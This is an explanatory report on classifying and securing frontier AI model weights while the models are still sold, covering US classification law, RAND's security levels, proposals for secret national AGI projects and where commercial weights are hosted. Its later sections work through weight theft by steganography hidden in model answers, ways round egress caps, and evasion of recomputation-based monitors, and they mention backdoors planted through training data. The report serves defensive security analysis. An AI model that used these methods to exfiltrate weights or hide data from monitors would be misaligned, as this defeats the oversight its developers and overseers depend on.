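# Can an AI Model Be Classified and Still Be Sold to the Public?

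## What it would mean to classify a model that the public uses

A government classifies information by formally marking it secret, and only cleared people may then see it. Some officials and researchers want the most capable AI models to have that status, or protection of equal strength, because of what a hostile state could do with a stolen copy. But the companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, serve hundreds of millions of people, often from data centres rented from other firms. Governments have faced similar conflicts over satellite navigation, satellite photographs, cryptography and jet engines, which all had military and commercial users at the same time.

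Whether a model can be classified and still be sold to the public depends a good deal on which part of it the government wants to keep secret, and on what the law lets a government do with something a private company made.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the notation f(x; w), x is the text that a user sends and w is the full set of weights. The function outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

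Training is the computation that produces w. The developer starts from more or less random numbers, runs the model on an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), a law article on how US intelligence rules apply to AI, stresses that the finished weights hold patterns rather than stored records. A model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training text, but nobody can open the weights file and look up a document.

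Inference is the use of the finished function, with w fixed and only x changing. Training costs far more than inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are old now, but the gap explains why anyone would steal weights, since a thief who has w avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs chips for inference and the model's architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, though RAND thinks the architecture might be worked out from the weights.

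A customer can use a hosted model without ever seeing its weights, w. The developer loads a replica, one full working copy of the weights, onto a group of chips in a data centre. The customer sends a request, x, over the internet, the chips compute f(x; w), and only the output is sent back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download w and run the model themselves. RAND points out that once a developer has released a model this way, guarding a particular copy no longer has any value.

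Weights are also the most plausible part of a model to lock away. They are stored in one or more files, which for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) total terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice. The ideas behind the training are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 study, finds them spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

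### US classification law and privately made weights

In the United States, the president sets most of the rules on classification by executive order. The current order, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets four conditions that must all hold before anyone may classify information for the first time.

One condition is that only an official with "original classification authority" may classify. This authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. Hundreds of officials have it, according to an Air Force notice quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Running an AI laboratory does not give a company executive this authority.

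The information must also fall within a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure would cause. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A frontier model with strong hacking abilities would probably meet both conditions easily, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, as well as vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. Being trained on public text would not obviously exempt the model, because the order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal individually. It is arguable, however, whether weights are a compilation in that sense.

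The remaining condition is difficult to meet because the information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. The order's definition of "information" includes the same test. Weights that a private company trained with its investors' money therefore do not count as information under the order, and an official has no power under it to classify them, however dangerous the official believes the model to be.

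The government could make the weights eligible for classification by buying them, or by paying for the training run under a contract that makes them a government product. It could also try to establish control over them, but the order defines 47 terms and "control" is not one of them. The definition in use in the 1990s referred to the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, a company that sold the government a subscription would not give it control, because the company would still decide who may hold the weights. A contract that gave an agency a veto over access would make a better case for control, though a court might disagree.

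A model that an agency has altered with its own secret data is different, because the agency produced the altered version. Intelligence law already makes a similar distinction. Feldman describes interim guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, dated November 2024. Under that guidance, an agency that acquires a commercial model does not thereby "collect" the data used to train it, but an agency that fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on data covered by the surveillance rules must follow those rules in full. The guidance deals with surveillance, not secrecy markings, so it is only an analogy.

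No later president has replaced Executive Order 13526. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, still gives it as the source of the rules for all three levels in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a statement from August 2026. No published amendment to the ownership test has come to light. According to Marotta's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI created the first classified "covered frontier model" designation. The ISOO statement came eleven weeks after that order, so the newer order evidently did not replace the older one.

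A president could sign a new classification order, as Obama did when he revoked those of 1995 and 2003, but it is doubtful that the order alone could extend classification to private weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that powers of this kind over AI would have to come from Congress, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, US courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight. Mark and Scher still think that dangerous models should stay off the market until the government can vouch for them.

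### If the government did classify the weights

If the government acquired control of a model and classified its weights, customers would not be the most obvious obstacle to the company's continuing to sell answers. The Obama administration's order defines "access" as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe learns nothing about the values of the weights.

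Staffing is a bigger problem. Anyone who could read the weights would need a clearance and a "need to know", which the order ties to a lawful and authorised governmental function. An engineer who makes a consumer chatbot run faster is not obviously performing one. The government could write a contract that makes the work a governmental function, as it does for weapons makers, but it would then be responsible for a consumer business. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also expected the strict separation of knowledge usual in secret programmes to reduce the companies' productivity too much. Her account of the workforce is based on informal impressions from dealing with the companies, not on a survey.

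The model's answers might also count as classified. The order recognises "derivative" classification, which covers restating classified information or "generating in new form" what is already classified. The chips compute every answer from the classified numbers, so an overcautious official could treat every answer as classified too, which would leave nothing to sell. This seems to me the less natural reading, as an answer about tax law does not disclose w. The order also tells agencies to prepare unclassified products from classified material where practicable. Even so, the rules are hard to apply to a model, because derivative classifiers must carry markings forward from their sources, and nobody can say which portion of several terabytes of numbers a given sentence came from. Feldman complains that intelligence law was written with filing cabinets and databases in mind, and the same is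 true of classification law.

Classification could also far outlast a frontier model's lead, which may disappear within months. It runs for ten years unless an official can name an earlier date, and it can run for 25. A company that held the information lawfully could challenge the marking, but the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. Over half were there because an agency had missed its own deadlines. The order forbids officials to classify anything in order to restrain competition, but a marking made for honest security reasons could still take one company's best product off the market and leave its rivals' products on sale.

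### Restricted Data, invention secrecy and export controls

Other laws do apply to private property, which is why people who want to protect weights keep returning to them. The most drastic is the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data are "born secret", meaning the law protects them from the moment they exist, whoever thought of them, even if no official has marked them. The Act could apply to a private model to the extent that its weights or answers conveyed nuclear weapons data, but not to the model's skill at hacking, biology or ordinary office work.

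Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication would harm national security, even when the inventor used only private money. Such an order could cover a training method or chip design described in a patent application, but not weights that a company keeps as a trade secret and never files with the patent office.

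Export controls forbid companies from transferring a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a government licence. They could stop a company from sending weights abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer in California, but not from sharing them with Americans who lack security clearances. The government used export controls in June 2026 in an order on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

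Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a new statute on AI research, but they think such a statute would be hard to defend in court. Research papers are speech, and a rule that stops people publishing them is a prior restraint, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Weights are probably easier to restrict. The argument for this relies on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export licences for an encryption program. The trial court treated the program as speech, but on Mark and Scher's account the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people do not ordinarily read. Weights look more like object code than like an academic paper. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and it is hard to be confident about how a court would rule on weights.

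Mark and Scher's other proposal is a licensing system, in which a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. They expect licensing to survive a free-speech challenge more easily than secret research would. Such a licence could keep a dangerous model off the market without classifying it.

### RAND's five security levels

Classifying a model does not stop someone from stealing its weights. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Its 2024 study offers a separate scale for how well a developer protects its weights, whatever their legal status. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and set out the defences needed at five levels. Each level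 also requires all the defences of the levels below it.

| Security level | What it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no fixed target | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
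| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The strongest states, concentrating on one target |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's effort as much as in skill. SL4 concerns operations that a capable institution can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 concerns the rare ones for which a state assembles a dedicated team and tailors its research to a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known and claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" them. That caution is warranted because RAND's experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what ordinary criminals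 can do. RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard.

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She had no public data to base this on, and the estimate is well over a year old. Her list of unsolved problems matters more here, because it includes whether inference can continue at SL5 or whether a model protected that well would have to be closed to customers.

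The first question for any plan to keep a model secret and still sell it is whether the weights can stay secret while copies of them answer the public all day, in buildings that the developer may not own. Another is how much the answers reveal, because a customer who collects enough inputs and outputs can train another model to imitate the original without access to its weights, a technique called distillation. The plan also has to be funded. The developer pays for training before it sells any answers, so if secrecy drives away most of the buyers, either the remaining buyers or the taxpayer must cover the cost of the next model.

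## Proposals to keep training secret while the public gets a product

A government that wanted to protect the strongest AI models without closing the market for AI could try having researchers train the strongest model at a guarded site while companies sold the public an older or weaker one. Several plans since 2024 contain some version of this idea. Most concern a future system, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. They also cover the guarded site in much more detail than the product.

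### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best known of these plans in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The government's relationship with the venture might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work under constant monitoring in a SCIF, a sealed facility for highly classified material. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

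Aschenbrenner expected civilian products to follow once "the initial peril has passed". Companies would then develop them privately, while military uses stayed with the government. He compared this to Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Today Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it can sell airliners to anyone. Release would depend on the world becoming stable, which is hard to put a date on. He also expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, but he did not explain in his discussion of civilian uses whether those sales would stop until the peril had passed.

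He presented this as a forecast more than a recommendation. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also expected the laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration might trigger the government project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his predictions, concludes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected. His deadline is 2028, so he could still be right about the project.

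In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the commission's sentence, which sets a goal but doesn't specify a site, product or budget. The comparison does not help much here because the Manhattan Project had no public customers.

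The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, offered a more concrete plan in its *Memos to the President* in January 2025. It wanted several "moonshot" programmes at once, reasoning that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the country could afford to try different approaches. One programme would put a large cluster of connected AI chips on a military base, where permits come quickly and government users would have ready access. A general would run it under the president's "AI Czar". The federal government would fully fund the moonshots, and a national infrastructure bank would use loans, guarantees and equity to draw private capital into longer-term construction. The group left the government to decide how to protect model weights and whether to nationalise the industry. Its memo does not cover how anyone would serve a model to the public. Since the moonshots are meant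 to acquire AI for national security, the companies would presumably keep selling their own models alongside them.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closest to planning for both secret training and a public product. The report was written for the firm Gladstone AI after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. It proposes moving AI research, including algorithm development, to new facilities far from cities and building new data centres with SL5 protection. Private laboratories would do the daily work, probably under Department of Energy supervision. An economic "offramp" would bring capabilities from the project to ordinary Americans without compromising national security. Harris and Harris treat the offramp as a requirement but list its design as an open question.

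The offramp matters because Harris and Harris would rely on investors for part of the project's funding. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, so Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. Investors would keep paying for more capable models and would receive the profits whenever the project had a model that it knew could be "sold securely". The government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The funding plan includes no test for whether a model can be sold securely, although much of the investors' return would depend on that decision.

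Hastings-Woodhouse describes a stricter arrangement without recommending it. She assumes that the government has taken direct control of AGI development and considers how to reduce the risks. The data centres are air-gapped, and a civilian board of technical experts must approve larger training runs and new internal uses of a model. She notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national defence, to take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Whether that would work in practice is contested. She argues that civilians should control the board because AGI would have broad civilian uses, but she does not explain how a product would be released or how the project would be funded.

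A laboratory could adopt the defences proposed for SL5 with or without a national project. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study on weights, described them in an interview for Tschirhart and Stockton's *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). He would keep the weights in data centres modelled on SCIFs, on servers disconnected from the outside world, and would investigate equipment suppliers for hidden flaws. He thinks only small groups would have to work under these conditions, since most laboratory work needs no direct read access to the full weights.

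| Proposal | What stays secret | Where the model runs | What the public gets, and when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Weights, training methods, military uses | A guarded cluster in the United States | Civilian products after the "initial peril" | Mainly Congress |
| US-China commission, November 2024 (quoted sentence only) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
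| Special Competitive Studies Project, January 2025 | Rules for weights still to be settled | One cluster on a military base, other programmes elsewhere | Silent | Federal funds, plus private capital for infrastructure |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Weights, algorithms, major project decisions | New SL5 data centres far from cities | An "offramp", including models that can be "sold securely"; no date | Investors for capabilities; government for security, control and oversight |
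| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Weights and other strategic information | Air-gapped data centres | Silent | Silent |
| SL5 work, 2025 and 2026 | Chiefly the weights | SCIF-like data centres | Unsolved, according to Thiergart in May 2025 | Nevo names nobody |

### The case for separate sites

Training and research involve far fewer people than a public product does. At a site with a few hundred users, guards can search everyone who leaves, and engineers can cut the network off from outside. A consumer service has to constantly accept requests from strangers and send back answers. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody yet has a way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. By contrast, he said, decades of trial and error have shown that cryptographic keys can be used 100 million times without being extracted.

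A product can also be less capable than the model in the laboratory. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet does not need the best hacking model, and companies already hold some models back while selling weaker ones. If the public model is twelve months behind the secret one, a spy who steals it from a commercial data centre does less damage than one who steals the secret model.

The company, however, must then sell a product a year behind its own best work, which it can do only while competitors have nothing much better. The joint venture in *Situational Awareness* would make a long delay easier to sustain by removing most American competition, but Chinese models would still be available. Harris and Harris note that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, launched in January 2025, matched o1, OpenAI's most advanced publicly available model at the time, on many benchmarks. When rivals are that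 close, the company may lose its customers if it delays release long enough to protect the secret model.

How much separation would disrupt a company depends heavily on whether the secret is the weights or the ideas behind them. Nevo would put the weights in a vault and leave most of the staff outside, so a company could keep its offices and many of its working habits. Harris and Harris want the research inside as well. Laboratory researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and RAND found that a short conversation can be enough to leak one. If that is right, securing the weights is not enough, and everyone who knows the best methods would have to work under guard.

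The tenfold figure deserves some caution because it rests on what researchers believe about their own work. To support it, Harris and Harris cite three conceptually simple techniques that they say raised DeepSeek's efficiency more than tenfold. But DeepSeek published those techniques itself. This suggests that a rival can also find such insights without stealing them, so a guarded research site would protect an American discovery only until someone else made it.

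### Shared chips, user feedback and lost time

Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a company can give more of its chips to customers during the day and more to researchers at night. Separating the two prevents this sharing and can leave chips idle. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 units of computing power, and its customers need 60 units for 12 hours during the day and 30 for 12 hours at night. Its researchers can use the remaining 40 units during the day and 70 at night, an average of 55. If the company puts 40 units behind an air gap for secret work, the researchers can't use the 30 units that customers leave free at night. They then have 40 units at all hours, about 27% less than their previous average.

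The actual loss could be smaller, because the company could use the spare units for experiments that need less protection or sell cheap overnight processing to customers who can wait. But an air gap would prevent it from moving computing power quickly between research and customers when either needed more.

A single guarded site is also easy to attack. After touring a data centre with former special forces operators, Harris and Harris reported that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. They think the weakness is cheap to fix, but if an attack succeeded, the project would have to stop work or move to less secure data centres, perhaps the same ones that serve the public. They also don't think the project could safely spread the secret cluster over several sites, because intelligence specialists told them the links between the sites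 would be too vulnerable.

Another objection is that products improve because people use them. Customers' complaints, corrections and abandoned conversations show a developer where a model fails. Harris and Harris themselves attribute much of Silicon Valley's success to competition and "rapid, open iteration". A guarded site could still get some feedback by importing records from the public service over a one-way connection, but those records would show the failures of the weaker public model. Researchers would have to guess how the stronger one behaves with millions of users, and it is hard to say how much worse the next model would be as a result.

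Imported records carry a security risk too, because anyone with an account can write text that ends up in them. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be China or Russia using access to the training data to plant a backdoor in an American superintelligence. He was describing an attacker who could read and change the data directly, which is much more access than a customer has. The project would still need to filter everything it brought in, and the filters would have to catch text that a state had designed to get past them.

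Delay is probably the most serious drawback. A security expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Construction alone can take well over a year. The chips would also need new designs, because manufacturers were already finalising designs without the necessary protections.

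The staff might not come either. Clearances would again be slow, and Tschirhart and Stockton report that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told them that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris are more hopeful because they think many researchers regard the work as a calling and would tolerate considerable inconvenience. They also propose replacing the government's vetting with a faster process.

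Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is without it. Suppose a laboratory leads its nearest rival by L months and would lose d months by moving. Let p be the probability that the rival steals the model if the laboratory stays, and q the probability if it moves. If theft reduces the lead to zero, the laboratory's expected lead is (1 − p)L if it stays and (1 − q)(L − d) if it moves. With illustrative values of L = 12, d = 6 and q = 0.2, moving leaves an expected lead of 4.8 months. Staying leaves 1.2 months if p is 0.9, but 8.4 months if p is 0.3. With these values, moving gives the longer expected lead only if p is above 0.6.

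Harris and Harris would put p close to 1, since they consider every American frontier laboratory "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence. But they rely heavily on anonymous interviews, and a spy inside a company may not be able to copy its weights. The assumption that theft reduces the lead to zero is also too strong because, as they point out, the country with more chips for inference could still get better results from the same model. Someone unconvinced by their evidence could reasonably prefer to keep training in existing buildings while new ones are being built, accepting that the models trained in the meantime would have weaker protection.

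### Protecting a model that is already on sale

One could argue that none of this separation is necessary. The US government has used Anthropic's Claude to process classified information, so it evidently trusts some servers that run the model. Servers safe enough for that information should also be safe enough for the model's weights.

But a company that also sells the model keeps copies of the weights in commercial data centres, which must be connected to the internet to serve customers. A thief needs only one copy and can choose the worst-protected one. Unless the government's version has substantially different weights, guarding it more closely does little to keep the model secret. Removing the commercial copies would close the consumer business. Approval for classified work is also weaker evidence of good security than it sounds, given RAND's list of intelligence agencies that have suffered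 severe breaches.

The argument works better for a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Such a model could in principle stay on protected servers, because no customer needs access to it. Today, though, a company that confined its frontier weights to servers able to withstand attacks by a state would first have to build much of the infrastructure, and its training could stop for months or even years in the meantime.

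A well-guarded research model loses most of this protection when the company copies it to commercial servers for sale, so somebody has to decide when the company may do that. Under Harris and Harris's funding plan, investors earn nothing from a model until it goes on sale, so they would have good reason to press for an early date. *Situational Awareness* predicts a project funded by Congress, in which officials would be under less financial pressure to release anything and could keep concluding that the danger had not passed.

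## Where the weights sit when a model serves hundreds of millions

A company that sells answers from a model has to run many full copies of the weights at once, often in buildings other firms own. How hard the weights are to steal depends on who can reach those copies and how much data leaves the buildings every day.

### One request, from the user to the chips and back

When someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, the text travels over an encrypted internet connection to an application programming interface (API) server, which receives requests for the model. The API server checks the account, records the usage and forwards the text to an inference server, which is the only one of the two that needs the weights.

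The developer usually runs the API server for its own chatbot, but many business customers use the model through a cloud company instead. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which also collected the customers' payments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at the next stage. The developer rents a virtual machine, a walled-off share of a physical computer, and installs its own software there. The cloud company owns the server underneath, the network switches and the connections between the chips, and its other customers may share some of this equipment. When the service starts, the developer's software copies the weights into fast memory attached to the AI chips. The weights stay there while the service runs because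 the chips have to read them again for each new token. The finished text goes back to the user through the API server.

The developer's engineers can manage the software remotely. The guards and the technicians who replace broken parts generally work for the cloud company or its contractors, so the people with physical access to the machines often don't work for the company whose weights are on them.

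Some copies of the weights have had much less protection than those in a guarded data centre. In May 2025 Thiergart said laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A laboratory would have to end the practice to meet SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels.

### The companies that host OpenAI and Anthropic

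OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, citing The Information. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several US sites. OpenAI chose SB Energy, in which it and the Japanese investor SoftBank each invested $500 million, to build and operate a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI decides how to group, cool and power the chips there. That control would let it design in stronger protection from the start, but another company's staff would still run the building.

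The number of hosts is also growing. OpenAI brought its models to Google Cloud in October 2026, so all three major US cloud companies now offer them (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). In November, Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. OpenAI also has agreements with Nvidia, Broadcom and Cerebras. When OpenAI announced the Cerebras deal, Sowa wrote in *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju* that OpenAI rented from Amazon and Google without using the AI chips those companies design, though this may have changed since.

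Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, lists the company's main supply agreements, which cover computing for all purposes.

| Supplier | Hardware | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 |
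| Broadcom | TPUs leased as equipment | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2029 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | First capacity in 2027 |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic warned investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host its models and also develop rival ones. Anthropic is now moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. Outside partners will still provide the property and power for these sites and run them day to day, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

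The best public evidence of where the weights sit is *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025), which reported in October 2025 that Claude ran on a million Trainium 2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips did inference, but Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers were busier. Unreleased weights may therefore have been in the same buildings as the public service. Plans for a separate research site would end this arrangement.

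There is no known breakdown of inference by country for either company. The location of the weights matters for export controls because a copy in a foreign data centre has already left the United States, even if nobody has stolen it.

A ban on public sales would still leave model weights in rented data centres. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which also require machines that hold the weights.

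### How many copies a public service needs

The number of replicas depends on how much text customers receive and how quickly each replica can produce it. The following example assumes a value for each.

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, the weights fill about 1.05 terabytes (TB). If each chip has 200 gigabytes (GB) of memory, one replica needs at least six chips to hold the weights, plus memory for the conversations it is processing. A thief who read the memory of a single chip would get only part of the model.

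Suppose that customers receive a trillion tokens a day. Divided among 500 million users, that is 2,000 tokens each, or about 1,500 words. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the service must produce about 11.6 million tokens a second. A replica answers many users at the same time, and if it produces 20,000 tokens a second in total, the average load requires

11,600,000 / 20,000 = 580 replicas.

Demand rises and falls during the day. To handle three times the average, a company would need about 1,700 replicas, or about 7,000 if each produced only 5,000 tokens a second. The exact number is uncertain, but a service of this size clearly needs hundreds or thousands of full copies of the model.

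### Why theft depends on bandwidth

An attacker who breaks into an inference server over the internet still has to get about a terabyte of data out of the building. This can take longer than the break-in, depending on how fast the connection is.

A public service sends its customers a lot of data in normal use. At two bytes a token, which is roughly what English text needs after compression, the trillion tokens in the example come to 2 TB a day, nearly twice the size of the model's weights.

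An attacker could try to hide the weights in those answers. For instance, where two words would suit a sentence equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account would receive the answers and decode them. Hiding a message in innocent-looking data is called steganography.

Let M be the size of the weights, E the amount of text that leaves each day and s the share of it that carries stolen data. The theft then takes

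T = M / (s × E) days.

If s is 1%, the attacker moves 20 GB a day and needs about 52 days to steal the weights. If s is 0.01%, the theft takes about 14 years, long after a frontier model has lost its lead. The share s depends partly on how much of the text reaches the attacker's accounts. For example, if those accounts received 5% of all the text and the attacker could use a fifth of it for hidden data, s would be 1%.

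A slower theft also gives the defender more time to notice. If the chance of detection is 1% each day, an attacker has about a 59% chance of remaining undetected for 52 days, but almost no chance over 14 years. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights could cut the time needed from months to days, though they tested this mainly on small models.

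### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or group of servers. A replica in the example produces at most 40,000 bytes of text a second, or about 3.5 GB a day, and normal service doesn't require it to send more. If separate network equipment enforces that cap, an attacker who controls one replica would need about 300 days to send out the weights. To do it that fast, the attacker would have to replace every answer with stolen data, which customers would notice immediately.

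The cap is much less useful against an attacker who controls the whole service. Each of the 1,700 replicas could send a different piece of the weights, and together they would send all of them in a little over four hours without any replica exceeding its limit. The attacker could also defeat the cap by taking over the equipment that enforces it. Services that produce images, sound or video need higher caps, which would let an attacker send out more stolen data.

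RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The example suggests both sides could be partly right, because the result depends so much on how many machines the attacker controls.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A cap on volume can't detect stolen data in answers of normal length. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing some answers to check whether the model produced them. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

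The method relies on the random numbers that decide which token the system picks. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the weights, the user's text and the seed can repeat the choice. If repeating it gives "big" but the original answer contains "large", someone may have tampered with the answer.

Honest runs can also differ slightly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the system picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest run with the recorded seed was to produce each token, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the few choices that rounding could plausibly have changed.

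In the proposed system, the API server logs every request and answer, along with the seed and the model version. A separate verification server, which can be air-gapped, reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates large differences. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the whole text already exists and the chips can process all its tokens in parallel.

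The researchers tested the method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a model from the Qwen family, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. For a 1 TB model with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, they calculate that the time needed would rise from about one day to more than 200. The service in the example sends twice as much data, so at 0.5% an attacker could finish in about 105 days. Extending that to 14 years would require a limit 50 times lower.

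False alarms could also be a problem. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens and a company checked all trillion of them each day, it would get 10 billion daily false alarms at 1%, or 100 million at 0.01%. Staff couldn't review that many individually, so the company would have to look for servers or accounts with unusually many flags. The paper suggests combining results in this way.

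The calculated limits also require that nobody alters the logs or the verification code, and that the attacker cannot predict which answers the system will check. The data must have no other way out, so the method does not cover stolen hardware, an upload from a developer's laptop or signals hidden in the timing of answers. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must also guard. Rinberg and colleagues present the system mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, with some groundwork for SL5.

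### Protecting weights in the chips' memory

Controls on outgoing answers don't stop a technician with physical access or another customer on the same equipment from reading the weights from the hardware. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the data that passed between a server and its AI chip.

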